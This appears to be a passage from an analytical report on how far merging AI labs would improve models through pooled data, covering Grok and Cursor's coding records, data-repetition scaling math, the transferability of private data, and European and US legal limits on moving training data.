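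Grok's rankings don't show a clear benefit from the merger. In February 2025, a month before it, Grok 3 led LMArena, a ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers. Grok 4 briefly led Artificial Analysis' index that July. But by May 2026 Grok 4.3 had fallen to 17th (刘, 2026, *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗*), even though xAI had access to X's posts throughout.

Results from xAI's rivals also suggest that owning a social network does little to raise a model's scores on general tests. Anthropic, which has no social network, had the two highest-scoring models in August 2026. Meta has far more users than X, but Llama 4 disappointed. However, general tests may miss the main benefit of X's posts, because few of their questions are about the day's news.

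### Cursor's records of programmers at work

Grok improved much more after SpaceXAI began working with Cursor. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) and use the same version of its index.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 56 |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 |
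| Claude Opus 5 | 63 |

Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* says that the model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor's records of developers working with AI agents. These records show how people and agents find their way around a codebase, which the finished code doesn't show. Cursor says that Grok 4.5 solves multistep tasks in less than half as many steps as comparable models.

SpaceXAI changed several things besides adding Cursor's data between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point jump came from that data. Musk said that Grok 4.5 used a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then serving Grok users on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* reports that SpaceXAI also trained the model on tens of thousands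 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and worked on removing duplicates from its data and scoring the data's quality. Musk had also reshuffled the staff after admitting that the company was behind in coding.

The larger model alone could account for a good part of the gain. Going by the MIT study of company secrets, three times the compute would raise the log-odds of a right answer by about 0.38, enough to take a model from 50% to 59% on that study's main test. (This assumes that the compute used for each token also tripled. It may not have, because Grok 4.5 uses only some of its parameters at a time.)

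The same problem affects any attempt to measure the value of X's posts. The AI business's capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than double the 2025 rate. The causes of Grok 4.6's progress are also hard to separate. 刘 reports that the model had longer supplementary training, selected data written by AI models, and a better optimiser, and warns against crediting its progress simply to the purchase of Cursor.

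SpaceXAI could settle the matter by training the same base model with and without Cursor's data, but it hasn't published such a test. SpaceX was by then renting a whole data centre to Anthropic, which weakly suggests that chips weren't SpaceXAI's main constraint.

### Pooling public text

Cursor had data that xAI lacked. Rival labs have much more similar collections, particularly of public web pages, code and books. Outsiders can't measure the overlap, but suppose two labs each have 10 trillion tokens, of which 8 trillion are the same. Together they have

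8 + 2 + 2 = 12 trillion tokens

so each lab gains only 20%, even though its partner's collection is as big as its own. If five labs share the same 8 trillion tokens and each has 2 trillion that no other lab has, the merged collection is 18 trillion, or 80% more than any one of them had.

Even these percentages overstate the benefit, because a lab that runs short of text can use the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how quickly repetition loses its value in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which drew on about 400 training runs. Their formula is

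D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is how many times the lab repeats them after the first pass. *D′* is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. They estimated that *R\** is about 15.4. A lab that goes through 10 trillion tokens four times has *R* = 3, which gives

10 + 10 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 37.3 trillion

This is nearly as good as 40 trillion unique tokens. The next table compares labs that train on the same total amount of text but have different amounts of unique text.

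| Total tokens used in training | One lab (10 trillion unique) | Two labs merged (12 trillion) | Five labs merged (18 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion | Worth 37.3 trillion | 38.0 trillion (+2%) | 39.1 trillion (+5%) |
| 400 trillion | Worth 152 trillion | 174 trillion (+15%) | 225 trillion (+48%) |

Pooling adds little in the first row because repeating data still works well. In the second row, a lab on its own would have to train on its text 40 times, and by then most of the benefit of repeating it is gone.

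If a lab has balanced model size and training data well, 1% more useful data improves its model about as much as 1% more compute. Compute has recently grown fourfold a year, so pooling five collections would improve such a lab's model about as much as two weeks of compute growth in the first row and a little over three months in the second.

The first row is probably closer to current practice. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. But the formula may be inaccurate for frontier models, because Muennighoff and colleagues' largest models had only 9 billion parameters. The overlap in this example is also invented.

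The labs may differ more in the text they discard than in the text they collect. Each one filters out spam, duplicates and badly written pages, and a better filter can improve a model without any new text. A merged project could apply the best lab's filter to all its data, but the method could also spread without a merger if a researcher moved to a rival lab.

### Pooling private data

The labs' private data overlaps less, but a good deal of it would be harder to use elsewhere.

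| Type | How much is unique to one lab | How useful it is to another lab |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed archives | Some, since publishers often sell to several labs | Very, if the licence allows it |
| User conversations | Nearly all | The questions more than the answers |
| Human-feedback data | Nearly all | Limited if the labs have different rules |
| Training tasks for agents | Those a lab builds itself, but labs also buy from outside suppliers | Very, if the difficulty is right |

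Licensed archives give labs the weakest reason to merge. Reddit, for example, has sold access to its posts to both Google and OpenAI, so merging those two would add no Reddit data. Other labs could gain access through a merger, but they could also buy a licence.

Extra user conversations help most with unusual requests. If a type of question comes up once in a million conversations, a lab with 100 million conversations has about 100 examples of it, and five such labs together have about 500. Each lab already has more than enough examples of common questions. A lab can use questions from another lab's users by having its own model answer them. The original answers are less useful because they come from a different model, although labs do sometimes train on rivals' outputs.

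Human feedback transfers worst between labs. Suppose one lab tells its raters to prefer short answers, another tells them to prefer thorough ones, and the two sets of rules agree on 80% of comparisons. Then 20 of every 100 ratings the first lab gets from the second push its model in the wrong direction. Collecting more of these ratings doesn't fix the problem, because the wrong ones all favor thorough answers over short ones.

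Feedback also goes out of date. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it collected new ratings of the latest version's answers every week to update the system that predicted people's preferences, which became less accurate as the model's answers changed. A rival's ratings would have a similar problem from the start, because they were collected on a different model's answers. A merged project could have an AI model re-rate the old examples under a single set of rules, but it would then be relying on the AI's judgement, which each lab can already get from its own model.

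A training task for an agent usually consists of a job, such as fixing a bug, a simulated computer to do it on, and an automatic check of the result. A task like this works with any model because the check doesn't depend on who made the attempt, but its difficulty has to suit the model. DeepSeek's GRPO method, for instance, relies on differences between a model's attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. If a model makes eight attempts and succeeds half the time, the chance of getting a mixture of successes and failures is over 99%. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance is

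1 − 0.99^8 − 0.01^8 ≈ 8%

The leading labs' models are at similar levels, so their tasks should mostly suit each other's models.

Cursor's data is the best real example of records that transferred. Its customers could choose models from several companies, so many of the records presumably show other labs' models at work, and SpaceXAI could still use them to train Grok. But SpaceXAI was behind in coding. Anthropic and OpenAI already have similar records from their own coding tools, and would gain less from each other than SpaceXAI may have gained from Cursor. As with Meta's hiring, a lab that was behind caught up with its rivals.

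### What can stop data from moving

Buying a company doesn't automatically give the buyer the right to train on its data. A publisher's licence may cover only one named company or one purpose, and users may have agreed to let one lab use their conversations without agreeing to share them with its rivals. Terms for business customers are often stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on their business customers' data by default, and a merged project would be bound by those promises.

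European law adds limits that a company can't remove by changing its contracts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, even data in a public post. X's European headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads enforcement against it.

The Commission's first case over Grok predates the merger. It went to Ireland's High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts for Grok, the first time it had used its power to do so. In August 2024 X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024). The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X* reports that the Commission dropped the case the next month, when X made the commitment permanent.

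In April 2025, two weeks after xAI bought X, the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether the companies had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggests that the merger may have prompted it, though the timing is the only evidence for that. (A second inquiry, which the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened in February 2026, is about sexualised images that people made with Grok and doesn't concern training data.)

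The regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025). The maximum fine would have been about $130 million based on the AI business's 2025 revenue alone, but it is about $750 million if the regulator counts all of SpaceX. Merging with a larger company can therefore make using the data riskier, though $750 million is only 6% of what the AI business spent on equipment and buildings that year. An order to stop using the data could do more harm than a fine, especially if it covered models already trained on it.

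European law doesn't forbid this kind of training altogether. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users who hadn't objected. But private conversations with a chatbot are more sensitive than public posts, and a company would find it harder to justify passing them to a new organisation.

A merger backed by the US government could get around some of these limits.

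| Limit | Could the US government override it? |
|---|---|
| Copyright and licences | Mostly, if it pays compensation |
| Business customers' contracts | Probably for American customers, with a new law and compensation |
| American users' consent | Partly, but the Constitution protects private communications |
| European data protection law | No |

American law already lets the government, and contractors acting with its authorisation, use copyrighted works without the owner's permission, and the owner can sue only for compensation. This removes the copyright problem for archives that the labs already hold, but it doesn't require publishers to hand over new material.

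Contracts and users' consent are harder to override. Congress could pass a law releasing the labs from their promises, but affected companies might claim compensation. Users could also challenge the law in court if it let a government project read their private conversations without a warrant.

Congress can't change European law. A project in the US could in practice train on copies of European data that it already held, but European regulators could act against the companies' business in Europe. The agreement that lets firms send personal data from the EU to the US also depends on limits on the American government's access to that data. A government-run lab that held millions of Europeans' conversations would strain that agreement.

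Customers could also leave. A law could release the conversations a lab already has, but a company that learned its confidential code was going to a government project might stop using the product. The project would then get one large batch of data and less new data afterwards.

### Does a shortage of data limit progress?

How much this matters depends on whether labs are short of data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that labs would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. So a shortage of public text is at least plausible by now. But merging labs wouldn't help much, since they would all be running out of the same text.

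Better training methods can also make up for missing text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues asked how well a lab could do with plenty of chips but a fixed amount of text. They trained on the same text repeatedly, used stronger safeguards against memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several models. Together, these methods needed about a fifth as much data as a standard approach. The experiments used only 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by frontier standards, so the gain may be smaller at full scale.

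Labs are also using compute to generate training data. SpaceXAI used model-generated text to teach Grok 4.6 reasoning and advanced technical ideas, and Anthropic has used its unreleased Model 2 to generate data. Where this works, more chips can partly make up for a shortage of data. Merged labs might then gain more data by pooling their chips than by pooling the data they already have.

The labs' spending suggests that they most lack realistic tasks and expert feedback. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on simulated environments for training agents. Meta's Scale AI deal and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor are weaker evidence, because Meta also wanted Scale's founder, and SpaceX also got a product, customers and staff.

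Models' uneven progress also fits this, since they are improving fastest on work that a computer can check, where labs can generate many tasks cheaply. To train a model for work that needs judgement, a lab has to pay experts to write tasks and grade the results, or get tasks and grades from its users. Pooling would help most with this data, because it is expensive and each lab has different examples. But it also depends most on each lab's own standards of good work, so a merged project would have to agree on standards before combining the examples.
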